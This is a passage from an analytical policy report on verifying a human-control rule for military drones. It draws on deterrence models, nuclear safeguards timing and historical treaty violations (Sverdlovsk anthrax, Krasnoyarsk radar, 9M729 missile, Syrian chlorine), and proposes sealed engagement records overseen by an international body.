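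A small example, simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. Each month the organisation judges whether A obeyed the rule. It wrongly gives a guilty verdict in 5 per cent of the months when A obeys, and correctly gives one in 80 per cent of the months when A cheats. If B retaliates after every guilty verdict, A has a 46 per cent chance of facing retaliation at least once in a year even if it always obeys. Suppose instead that the organisation withholds all twelve verdicts until the end of the year, and B retaliates only if at least three are guilty. A's risk falls to 2 per cent if it obeyed all year, but retaliation is still almost certain if it cheated all year.

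| | Retaliation after each bad verdict | Retaliation once a year, after three or more bad verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Honest state's chance of retaliation in a year | 46% | 2% |
| Cost of retaliation needed to deter one month of cheating | 1.3g | 15g |
| Honest state's average loss in a year | 0.8g | 0.3g |

The retaliation has to be much heavier, because a single month of cheating will rarely produce three bad verdicts. But an honest state faces retaliation so seldom that its average loss is lower. The organisation also has to keep the monthly verdicts secret until the end. If A knew in December that it had eleven clean verdicts, it could cheat for the rest of the month without any risk of reaching three bad ones.

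Some of the assumptions behind these results fit a war quite well. Two armies that attack each other hundreds of times a day meet repeatedly. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that late information comes with the date it refers to, and the glass boxes would provide that date. A fixed date for opening records would also limit the delay, but an unlimited right to postpone would remove that limit. Their result for two players doesn't require a limit, and even allows some information never to arrive, provided that the information that does arrive is nearly perfect.

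These models also assume that the game has no known end and that every round has the same stakes, which fits war badly. A war may be over before B reads about the attacks that decided it, and an army that expects to win by June has little reason to worry about retaliation the following February. The model of Pearce and colleagues also assumes that both partners receive the information at the same time. B might instead learn about a violation early from intercepted messages and retaliate before A knows why, so that A mistakes the retaliation for an unprovoked violation.

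The finding that late reports can help is therefore best read as advice on handling unreliable verdicts. An organisation that suspects a violation might do better to wait and look for a pattern than to announce each doubtful case. The finding doesn't justify waiting when the evidence is clear, because A would keep gaining during the delay.

### How nuclear inspectors decide what counts as soon enough

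Nuclear safeguards aim to deter states "by the risk of early detection", according to a 1972 IAEA document quoted in *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020). Both what counts as early and how often the agency inspects depend on the nuclear material.

| Material | Time needed to make bomb parts | Agency's goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
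| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

For the most dangerous material, the agency's target time for detecting a diversion is longer than the time a state would need to make weapon parts. Inspecting often enough to close that gap would presumably cost too much and disrupt the plants. The agency accepts that it might discover a diversion only after the parts exist. It relies partly on the state still having to assemble a weapon and probably wanting more than one.

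Avenhaus and Krieger separate models in which a violator's gain depends on how long the violation goes undetected from models in which all that matters is whether the inspector detects it by a deadline. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) calls this deadline the critical time, meaning the longest that a violation may go undetected if the agreement is to serve its purpose. The formula with g belongs to the first group, since a violator gains about half as much from cheating for six months as from cheating for twelve. Diverting material for a nuclear bomb belongs to the second, since discovering the diversion a week after the state has its bomb is much worse than discovering it a week before.

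For a human-control rule, bomb-making time corresponds most literally to the time an army needs to switch its drones to autonomous mode. That may be a second if both modes are already installed, or a night if technicians have to load new software. A system that waits until the data lose their combat value could not detect the switch that quickly.

Nitze's standard, that the other side should learn of a violation in time to respond, is more useful because it ties the deadline to how long the autonomous mode takes to change the course of the war. If A needs six weeks of autonomous attacks to break through B's lines, a verdict in the fifth week might let B respond in time, perhaps by moving its air defences or abandoning the rule itself, but a verdict after a year would be too late. In a war of attrition where the mode merely saves A some operators, B might tolerate a delay of many months.

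This suggests that inspectors could check the zero-knowledge proofs of signed orders monthly, or even weekly near the front, and see the full records only after a year. The frequent checks would miss an operator who approved everything, but they should catch an army that had stopped using operators altogether, which is probably the violation most likely to decide a battle.

Daley similarly argues that if monitors of advanced AI discover a forbidden training run only after someone has finished and copied the model, they have "information, not a warning". He wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences, starting with measures such as closer inspection or the loss of reciprocal market access. Agreeing in advance would also help with drones, because negotiating the penalty after a verdict would add months to T.

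### Are certain penalties better than quick or severe ones?

In the formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty, but people don't seem to behave that way. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found much better evidence that a higher chance of being caught prevents crime than that longer prison sentences do. The evidence was weaker for a higher chance of going to prison after being caught.

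Researchers know less about how the speed of punishment affects deterrence, even though the idea that punishment should come quickly goes back at least to Cesare Beccaria in 1764. In a 2001 study, Nagin and Greg Pogarsky asked university students whether they would drive home drunk. The students' answers depended on how likely and how severe the punishment was, but its timing made no clear difference. Questionnaire answers are only weak evidence of what people would actually do.

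Trials of swift punishment for people on probation have had mixed results. In a Hawaiian programme, judges warned people that every failed drug test or missed appointment would lead to a few days in jail almost immediately. In a randomised trial published in 2009, 21 per cent of participants were arrested for a new crime within a year, compared with 47 per cent of those on ordinary probation. But a later trial with about 1,500 people in four places on the US mainland found no significant difference in new arrests. The Hawaiian programme also made punishment more certain, so its results can't show the effect of speed alone.

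This research gives some support to sealed records, which make discovery more likely but later. But a government choosing weapons for an offensive is very different from a person on probation in Honolulu. It has advisers who can work out the odds, it can hide evidence on a large scale, and there may be no authority strong enough to punish it. Researchers also can't test deterrence in war with a randomised trial. The safest inference is that a moderate penalty that states expect to face would deter better than a ruinous one that they expect other governments to waive.

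### Deterring commanders

The person who switches a drone to autonomous mode may have different reasons from the government. If a captain's radio links have failed and his soldiers are under fire, breaking the rule could save their lives that night. He won't notice if his country has to pay a fine two years later, and he might even get a medal for what he did.

Personal liability would give a commander something to lose. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders are responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. There is no time limit for prosecution. But breaking a human-control rule would not be a crime under the statute just because a treaty forbade it, and an autonomous attack on a tank might be lawful in every other way.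 The treaty would have to require states to punish violations in their own courts, as the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines does.

Prosecution can come very late. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia charged the Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić in July 1995, the same month his forces murdered thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica. Serbian police arrested him in 2011, and the tribunal convicted him in 2017. At δ = 0.99 a month, a sentence 22 years away weighs about 7 per cent as much as one today. The tribunal had existed for two years before the massacre and did not deter Mladić, who may have doubted that anyone would ever arrest him.

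Some evidence is more hopeful. Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons, in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016), found that governments tended to kill fewer civilians after accepting the court's authority and when it was actively prosecuting. Governments that join may already be less inclined to kill civilians, and the study tried to allow for this, but that explanation is difficult to rule out. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are not members of the court.

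One advantage of individual liability over a fine on the state is that it can outlast the government. A general on the losing side may face a court even if the state that gave him his orders has collapsed. If his side wins, he is probably safe at home, but he may risk arrest when he travels abroad.

Engagement records would make these cases easier to prove, but that would also give commanders a reason to destroy the records. If losing a record carried a much lighter sentence than breaking the rule, a guilty commander would prefer to lose it.

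But the long delay applies only to outsiders. A's own military police could open the record of the bridge strike on the morning of 4 March without telling B anything. If A's government wanted its officers to obey the rule, it could relieve a captain of his command within days, and it would have a reason to do so because the organisation would read the same record in September. The formula then applies twice, with a T of about a year for the government and perhaps a week for the captain. This works only when the captain acted on his own, because the military police would have no interest in looking if he was following orders from the capital.

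## What happened when earlier violations were discovered late?

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests and arguing about how to detect secret explosions. Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought they had neglected what would happen after a violation was detected. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his warning that even a high chance of detection will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), written for the RAND Corporation, had made the same argument a year earlier. The argument is a version, without numbers, of the deterrence condition that a violator must expect a response that harms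 it more than the violation benefits it.

Iklé doubted most of the possible responses. He thought people around the world would soon forget the violation, and the injured government might care more about its other long-term policies than about an evasion it could no longer prevent. That government could build the forces it would have had without the treaty, but he expected this "restorative" response to deter weakly. A cheat would reason "heads you lose, tails we're even", because it would gain if nobody caught it and otherwise be no worse off than without a treaty. A threat to rearm beyond that point would deter better, but carrying it out would leave the injured side with a larger defence budget and a faster arms race.

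If State B retaliated by switching its own drones to autonomous mode, as in the repeated-game models, its response would be restorative. Those models assume State A would rather keep the rule than see both sides drop it, but the violator Iklé describes doesn't much mind losing the treaty.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspections. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty but violated it from the first day by never stopping its programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes.

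In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States asked Moscow about it in 1980, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) recounts that in 1984 the first of Washington's regular reports on treaty compliance concluded that the Soviet Union had an offensive biological weapons programme. The paper is a good record of what the United States concluded and when, but it is not neutral, because Christopher Ford was a senior State Department official for arms control.

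The 1984 report was right about the programme. It also accused Moscow of helping to produce and use toxins in war, the "yellow rain" allegation. Roberts writes that the Reagan administration failed to build support for this claim, and that many allies decided they could not trust American evidence. The weakness of the yellow rain claim probably made it easier to dismiss what the report got right about the programme.

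Much better evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. The American and British governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately in 1990, and their experts visited four institutes in January 1991. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the work had continued and ordered it to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit each other's facilities, but the visits gradually stopped within a few years and never included Russia's military laboratories.

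Nobody outside Russia knows how much of the programme survived. According to Ford, the United States still judged in its 2005 report that Russia had an offensive programme. In 2010 it reported finding no sign that current research had a forbidden purpose, and in 2020 it said it still could not conclude that Russia had destroyed or converted what it inherited.

### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could help direct interceptor missiles. Such radars took years to build, so the rule was meant to give each side a long warning if the other began preparing a nationwide defence.

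In September 1979 the Soviet government approved a radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia (Podvig, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, 2002). An American satellite first detected it in July 1983 (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, 1985). Washington declared it a violation in 1984. Moscow insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

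Soviet officials privately knew that the radar violated the treaty. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inland. George Washington University has published a translation. The note would have settled the dispute, but the United States had no right to ask for it.

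American judgments about the radar's purpose were less reliable. In July 1988 twenty senators told President Reagan that its site and power strongly suggested a role in missile defence. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) cites a more ordinary explanation from a June 1986 CIA report, and Hoffman considers that explanation accurate. According to the report, the radar was meant to close a gap in early warning, and planners had put it inland because the site was near transport and saved money. The report stayed secret until 2000.

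The American debate over a response went much as Iklé had feared. In July 1988 Reagan's national security adviser, Colin Powell, sent him *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, with a staff paper on whether to call the radar a "material breach", which would have given the United States grounds to suspend the treaty. Reagan's advisers disagreed, but no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty, and nobody had a military response in mind. Some warned that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would make the country look weak. In *National Security Decision Directive 312*, which the State Department has published, Reagan did order officials to prepare responses by 1 November in case construction resumed.

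Washington could also withhold START, a treaty the two governments were negotiating to cut long-range nuclear weapons. Both options in the staff paper included telling Moscow that there would be no START until it dealt with the radar. The threat was believable partly because the Senate has to approve treaties by a two-thirds majority. In February 1987, the Senate had voted 93 to 2 for a resolution calling on the Soviet Union to dismantle the radar, according to a presidential report from the Reagan Library (1987).

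Moscow sought concessions in return for complying with the ABM Treaty. In September 1987 it let members of Congress visit the site, where their group took more than 1,000 photographs, and in October Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to construction. Hoffman writes that a month later his senior ministers suggested continuing to press for concessions in return for action on the radar. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that in July 1988 Soviet negotiators offered to dismantle it if the United States promised to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years. The next month, according to a State Department history, one of the negotiators conceded over a private lunch that the radar was in the wrong place.

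On 23 October 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament. He also called the radar a blunder that had made Washington wary of further agreements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He claimed the leadership had needed time to learn the truth. Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had signed the ministers' memo two years earlier.

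The United States had already worked out how to undo the violation. *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, written by Paul Nitze and Timbie in September 1988, proposed that no early-warning capability should remain and that rebuilding it should take as long as negotiators had assumed in 1972. That meant removing both antennas and their buildings, although the power supply might stay. Nitze's standard for verification stressed discovering a violation in time to respond, and the proposal would in effect have restored that time. The Soviet Union began to dismantle the radar and never filled the gap in its coverage. Podvig considers the gap minor, since the only American missiles that could exploit it were unsuited to a disarming first strike, so Moscow lost little by giving up the radar.

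### One missile, two kinds of test

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. Within a few years Russia was developing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729.

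An exception in the treaty helped Russia disguise the violation. A state could test a missile from a fixed launcher to a range beyond 500 kilometres if it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, Dan Coats, the head of US intelligence, explained in 2018 that Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either kind of test could pass as lawful, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile missile of forbidden range. The two-mode drone presents a similar difficulty.

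Russia began flight tests of the 9M729 cruise missile in 2008. The United States raised the missile with Russia in May 2013 and announced in July 2014 that Russia had violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied the accusation for years. Dan Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, said that Russia also kept asking for more details to learn how the United States had found out. Russia admitted that the missile existed only after Washington published its designation, and then claimed that its range was within the treaty's limit.

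The United States restricted exports to the missile's designer in 2017 and complained at many meetings, without result. By late 2018, Russia had several battalions equipped with the missile. *United States Withdraws from INF Treaty* (Dahlgren, 2019) records that the United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

Leaving the treaty was a restorative response, because it freed the United States to build such missiles too. In Coats's view, Russia had wanted to keep the United States bound while secretly arming itself, and the withdrawal took away that advantage. But according to Ford, Moscow had openly wanted to end or change the treaty since at least 2004, so the withdrawal also gave Russia much of what it wanted.

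Russia has since used the missile in Ukraine. Ukrainian officials counted two launches in 2022 and 23 between August and October 2025, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). Ukrainian prosecutors say one of the missiles flew more than 1,200 kilometres on 5 October 2025 and killed five people near Lviv. Experts who examined photographs of debris for Reuters' *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse* thought it very probably came from a 9M729, although Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs were taken. The prosecutors belong to one side in the war, and Russia still denies that the missile can fly that far. If the prosecutors are right, public evidence of its range arrived eleven years after the American finding and six years after the treaty ended.

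### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. The convention took effect for Syria on 14 October that year. Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. In April 2014, before the last of them had left the country, people in northern Syria began to report that helicopters were dropping barrels of chlorine.

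Outsiders therefore suspected a violation within days. Establishing who was responsible took much longer, mainly because investigators lacked permission to assign blame. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, confirmed the use of chlorine in September 2014, but its mission had no mandate to name the culprit. The UN Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW team to do so in August 2015. A year later the team blamed government forces for chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015. In October 2017 it also blamed them for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia then vetoed an extension of the team's mandate.

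In June 2018 OPCW members voted to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. Its new team attributed chemical attacks from March 2017 to the Syrian air force three years after they happened. It attributed the chlorine attack on Douma, which killed 43 people on 7 April 2018, after nearly five years. The day after the Douma attack, the rebels who held the town had agreed to leave.

Some governments acted before these findings came out. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days after Khan Shaykhun, and struck again with Britain and France a week after Douma. On 21 April 2021 the convention's members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW. Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

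### Was the delay to blame?

| | Soviet biological weapons | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile | Syrian chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | No development, production or stockpiling | Early-warning radars only on the edge of the country, facing outward | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | No possession or use |
| Violation began | March 1975, when the convention took effect | Approved in September 1979 | Flight tests from 2008 | October 2013 for undeclared stocks, April 2014 for attacks |
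| Others suspected it | 1979 to 1980 | July 1983 | By May 2013 | Within days of the attacks |
| Established | US finding in 1984, Russian admission in 1992 | US finding in 1984, Soviet admission in 1989 | US finding in 2014, which Russia denies | International findings from August 2016 |
| Response | Private pressure and joint visits | No START until Moscow dealt with the radar | Export restrictions, then US withdrawal in 2019 | Air strikes in 2017 and 2018, loss of voting rights in 2021 |
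| Did the violator keep its gain? | For at least 17 years, and perhaps in part since | No | Yes | Yes, until the government fell |

Delay in proving a violation did the most damage in the biological weapons case. For ten years after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, Moscow could blame contaminated meat while its biological weapons programme continued. Only Pasechnik's testimony made the denials hard to sustain.

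The Soviet Union had been building the radar for about four years before anyone noticed, and it did not admit the violation for another six. It gained almost nothing in those ten years because it never finished the radar. Discovering the radar before it worked was what mattered, much as nuclear inspectors care about finding diverted material before it becomes a bomb.

In the other two cases, governments knew about the violation early enough but lacked a response that the violator feared. The United States confronted Russia over the 9M729 missile five years before it reported that Russia had deployed several battalions of them. It struck Syria within three days of the Khan Shaykhun attack, but government forces were dropping chlorine again within a year. Reports of chemical attacks became rare after the 2018 strikes, although the United States alleged one more in May 2019. By then Assad had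 retaken most of the areas where he had used the weapons, so it is unclear how much the strikes contributed to the decline. Syria lost its voting rights after the attacks had already become rare, so the penalty could deter little.

The Syrian case also suggests that agreeing on a response in advance is not enough. In September 2013 the Security Council decided to impose measures if Syria broke its promises. But those measures needed another vote, and Russia and China vetoed them in February 2017. By contrast, under the "snapback" clause of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return unless the council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not prevent their return. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

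Late proof changed Moscow's behaviour most clearly in the case of the Krasnoyarsk radar and, for a time, in the biological programme. In both cases the evidence reached leaders who wanted something from the West. Ford argues that Moscow's compliance since 1984 has followed its relations with Washington, improving as the Cold War ended and worsening in the 2000s. That would explain why Gorbachev's government demolished the radar in response to American evidence, while Vladimir Putin's government responded to such evidence only with denials. It also means that the refusal to sign START may have contributed less to the demolition than the sequence of events suggests.

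### Do violations wreck agreements?

Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue from the record that cheating does not necessarily show a treaty has failed, and that states can sign new agreements before resolving old violations, contrary to what many politicians assume. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded the INF Treaty in 1987 while the Krasnoyarsk radar, an unresolved violation, was still standing. Syria's chemical attacks did not lead many other states to use such weapons in war, and North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not start a rush for nuclear weapons.

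They also point out that a damaged treaty can still be useful. American officials had worried since at least 2010 about Russian compliance with the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights. Yet information from those flights was critical to the United States in dealing with Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014, and it could share that information without exposing its spies. Similarly, if A broke the drone rule ten times in a year, the treaty organisation could still learn a good deal from A's sealed records of several thousand other attacks.

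The evidence is weaker than it first appears. Most states did not want to use chemical weapons and could not quickly build a nuclear bomb, so their restraint is little evidence of how violations affect states that are tempted. Egel and Vaynman also claim that Soviet violations did not cause the collapse of SALT II, the 1979 agreement on long-range weapons. But when Reagan announced in 1986 that the United States would no longer observe its limits, he gave Soviet cheating as a reason. The INF Treaty did end over a violation. It is safer to conclude that agreements often survive cheating when the other parties still benefit from them.

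Roberts describes a different problem in treaties with many members. A violation may threaten only one or two of them, and the rest have little reason to respond. He notes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. He adds that governments may find disputing American evidence more convenient than acting on it. A sealed record of the bridge strike could remove that excuse, but it would not give a distant country a reason to quarrel with A.

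### How much can four cases show?

The four cases can't show how often the prospect of late discovery deters violations, because they leave out the times it succeeded. If a Soviet general once proposed a second illegal radar and his colleagues rejected it because a satellite would see it, there would be no violation to list. The cases also leave out violations that remain secret and those that a government discovered but kept to itself, perhaps because it could not reverse them and feared that publicity would encourage others to cheat.

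These cases can still rule out some sweeping claims. Krasnoyarsk shows that discovery after several years can be useful, and the 9M729 shows that detection alone does not always stop a determined state. Finer conclusions are risky because the cases are not independent. Moscow was the violator in three of them and used its veto to protect the violator in the fourth.

Three of the cases also concern weapons built in peacetime. The Soviet Union took years to build the radar, could not move it, and could not quickly rebuild it after demolishing it. State A, by contrast, could reload a deleted autonomous mode overnight, so deleting it would not restore State B's warning time in the way Nitze and Timbie demanded.

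Syria's chemical attacks are the case most similar to the bridge strike, because its forces broke the rule in combat and could gain from an attack by the next day. But chlorine and sarin leave traces in soil and blood, and investigators recovered some of the cylinders, so they could often establish that someone had used a chemical weapon even when the government obstructed them. A missile's crater doesn't show whether a sergeant or a program chose the truck as the target.

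The United States and the Soviet Union also expected to keep negotiating for years, so withholding START gave leverage. B is already at war with A and has no such treaty to withhold.

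## Who would run such a system, and would states accept it?

State A and State B will agree on very little once they are at war, so a treaty has to settle beforehand who can ask for the record of the bridge strike and what happens if A refuses. Arms control has two main models for this. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an international organisation, the OPCW, inspects the members. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries inspected each other.

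### From the hash to the penalty

The last column of this table is one possible design for drones. No government has proposed it.

| Decision | Chemical Weapons Convention | New START | Possible choice for drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data? | The organisation, which receives members' declarations | Each side kept the other's | The organisation and several governments, each with a copy of the hashes |
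| Who may ask to look? | Inspectors on routine visits, or any member that suspects a violation | Each side, up to 18 times a year | The organisation at random, or any member within a yearly quota |
| How long does a state have? | 10 days to answer questions; 108 hours to give access to a suspected site once inspectors reach the country | Inspectors came at short notice | 10 days to confirm that it holds the record; 30 days to produce it once the secrecy period ends |
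| What does refusal mean? | A breach | A breach, which the other side could answer in kind | A breach, as are accidental losses above an agreed rate |
| Who judges? | A council of 41 members, after the inspectors report | Each government for itself, after talks in a joint commission | Examiners from neither side, whose findings of fact members cannot overturn |
| What follows? | Loss of rights, joint measures or referral to the UN | Countermeasures or withdrawal | Penalties fixed in advance, which apply unless members vote to lift them |

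Storage is the easiest of these decisions. A could give its daily hash-tree root to a dozen governments, including B's, without trusting any of them to keep a secret. Mutual inspection wouldn't work for opening records, because B would be watching A's video during the war. A third party has to open them, so the chemical weapons model fits better.

B is the state most likely to complain, and it may do so falsely. Under the chemical weapons rules, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it. That takes 31 of the 41 votes, so a few allies can't block it. A government that abuses the procedure may have to pay for the inspection. Under the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, by contrast, a majority of the members voting must approve a fact-finding mission. The chemical weapons rule looks better for drones, because A's allies might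 easily block a majority. But governments have been reluctant to accuse each other under either treaty, which is another reason for random requests.

The deadline needs two parts because A may keep the record closed for about a year. If B complains on 12 April, A would have until 22 April to confirm that it still holds the record. That would make it hard for A to claim in September that a shell had destroyed the archive in March.

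Examiners also need permission to say who or what selected the target. Without it, they would face the same limit as the OPCW's investigators in Syria, who at first had no mandate to name a culprit.

If the organisation opened 1,000 records a year and two people spent two days on each, it would need about 20 full-time examiners. Inspecting glass boxes at bases and guarding the site where examiners watch the videos would take more people, but the OPCW already employs about 500, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

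### What the negotiators have written

The texts under negotiation in Geneva contain almost none of this. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS would require states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may have violated humanitarian law. A would therefore investigate its own strike at the bridge, and B would have no right to see the result. The draft does not provide for inspectors or require states to keep records. It encourages states to share their experience of legal reviews, in which they check whether a new weapon is lawful. This sharing would be voluntary and would take national security into account.

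Delegates argued about that passage at the final session in early September 2026. According to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), Peru was willing to drop the word "internal". Ukraine said that the duty to suppress and investigate violations was not limited to a state's own jurisdiction. Mozambique wanted each state to decide how to carry out that duty.

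Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, which attended as observers, made the proposal closest to sealed records. They suggested that states should retain "records such as operational logs" sufficient to review how the weapons had functioned. The word "should" would have made this a recommendation, and the logs would have stayed with the state, which could edit them. Asking states to also deposit a hash of each log on the day of the attack would have made later edits detectable.

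Some governments worry about even modest openness. Just before the group adopted its report, Türkiye stated that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data, according to another United Nations transcript. Sealed records would require neither, so this objection alone does not rule them out. Türkiye also said that references to human control should not mean constant direct control of a weapon, a more basic objection to a strict human-control rule.

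Russia's position would leave examiners with no common standard to apply. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at a preparatory meeting the following week, the Russian delegate accepted that human control matters but said that states should choose its forms and methods. If A may define control for itself, an examiner can establish what the sergeant did but not whether he exercised enough control. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

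Supporters of a binding treaty have also concentrated on what it should forbid. In August the ICRC (2026) asked for two main additions to the draft, neither of which concerns verification: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and a rule limiting them to targets that are military by nature. That month Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states, including 66 parties to the convention, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, which has no verification provisions.

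The experts now have until 2028 to write an instrument, so they could still add it. But the forum is not encouraging. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that procedural disputes in November kept the parties from reviewing how they carry out their existing convention, which disappointed the UN's disarmament chief.

### Do armies already have to record their attacks?

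The best-known national policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its January 2023 version mainly governs what happens before a weapon enters service. Engineers must test the weapon realistically, and senior officials must approve many autonomous designs before development and again before fielding. The directive does not require units to store the video, commands and operator's identity for each attack.

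The first version, from 2012, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft to ensure that, if the radio link failed, the weapon would not choose a target that no operator had selected. If A had followed such a policy, its drone would have held fire after 14:03 unless the sergeant had already chosen the truck. But B could not check whether A had followed it.

The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI call for "traceable" systems, with methods, data sources and documentation that people can audit. A political declaration led by the United States in 2023, which more than 50 states have endorsed, has similar language about audits by a state's own defence personnel. But Britain's delegate said in September that "traceable" usually refers to reconstructing how an AI system reached its output, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. An army could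 therefore have a fully traceable recognition program and no record of whether anybody ordered an attack.

*Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) distinguishes internal transparency, which lets an army's own people understand a system, from external transparency, which lets outsiders evaluate it. Marijan expects armies to accept internal transparency much more readily, and thinks outside audits of military AI are unlikely. Armies already record many drone attacks for their own purposes, so the main new requirement would be to seal those recordings and eventually show them to someone else.

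### Is a rule without verification worth having?

Some governments would refuse any treaty they couldn't verify, with good reason. If B keeps an operator for every drone while A secretly doesn't, B needs more soldiers than A and attacks more slowly. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme for at least 17 years under a convention without inspections. Fujimoto and Benz say inspections were never added because many governments and companies were involved, research skills had spread worldwide, and peaceful and military work overlapped. They expect military AI to pose an even harder problem, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

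Governments that don't want a treaty can also use this argument, because they lose nothing by demanding verification and then calling it impossible. A government that sincerely wants verification should be willing to fund trials of sealed records. If it refuses to test them, it probably has another reason for objecting.

Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) argues for relying on clear prohibitions, which can stigmatise a weapon even among states that never join the treaty. In 1995 states banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in war. The protocol contains no inspections, and armies and surgeons kept using other lasers. The mine treaty relies on annual reports from its members, and campaigners publish their own monitoring. The treaty also makes a distinction much like a human-control rule, because it bans mines that explode when a victim approaches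 but does not cover those that a soldier detonates by remote control.

But stigma depends on somebody noticing the violation. Doctors can examine a blinded soldier, and a deminer can dig up a mine and see how it works, but the burnt truck at the bridge offers no comparable evidence of a violation. An unverified rule might still discourage a company from advertising autonomous attack modes or a government from parading them, but it would put much less pressure on an army that used one quietly.

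Norms also weaken when states feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. They gave six months' notice, so other states had more warning than they would have had of a secret violation. But inspections would not have kept them in, because they had decided they needed the mines.

Russia and others argue that existing law is enough. Russia's delegate told the September meeting that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. A more detailed version of this argument would start from commanders' existing duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions. If the attack on the truck met those duties, nobody is better off because a sergeant pressed the button, and if it was unlawful, a court can convict those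 responsible whether a person or a machine selected the target.

That is a fair challenge to the human-control rule, but it does not remove the need for records. A prosecutor applying existing law would want to know what the commander could see, what limits he had set and whether the software exceeded them. Governments that oppose a new treaty could therefore accept a duty to seal engagement records as a way of applying existing treaties.

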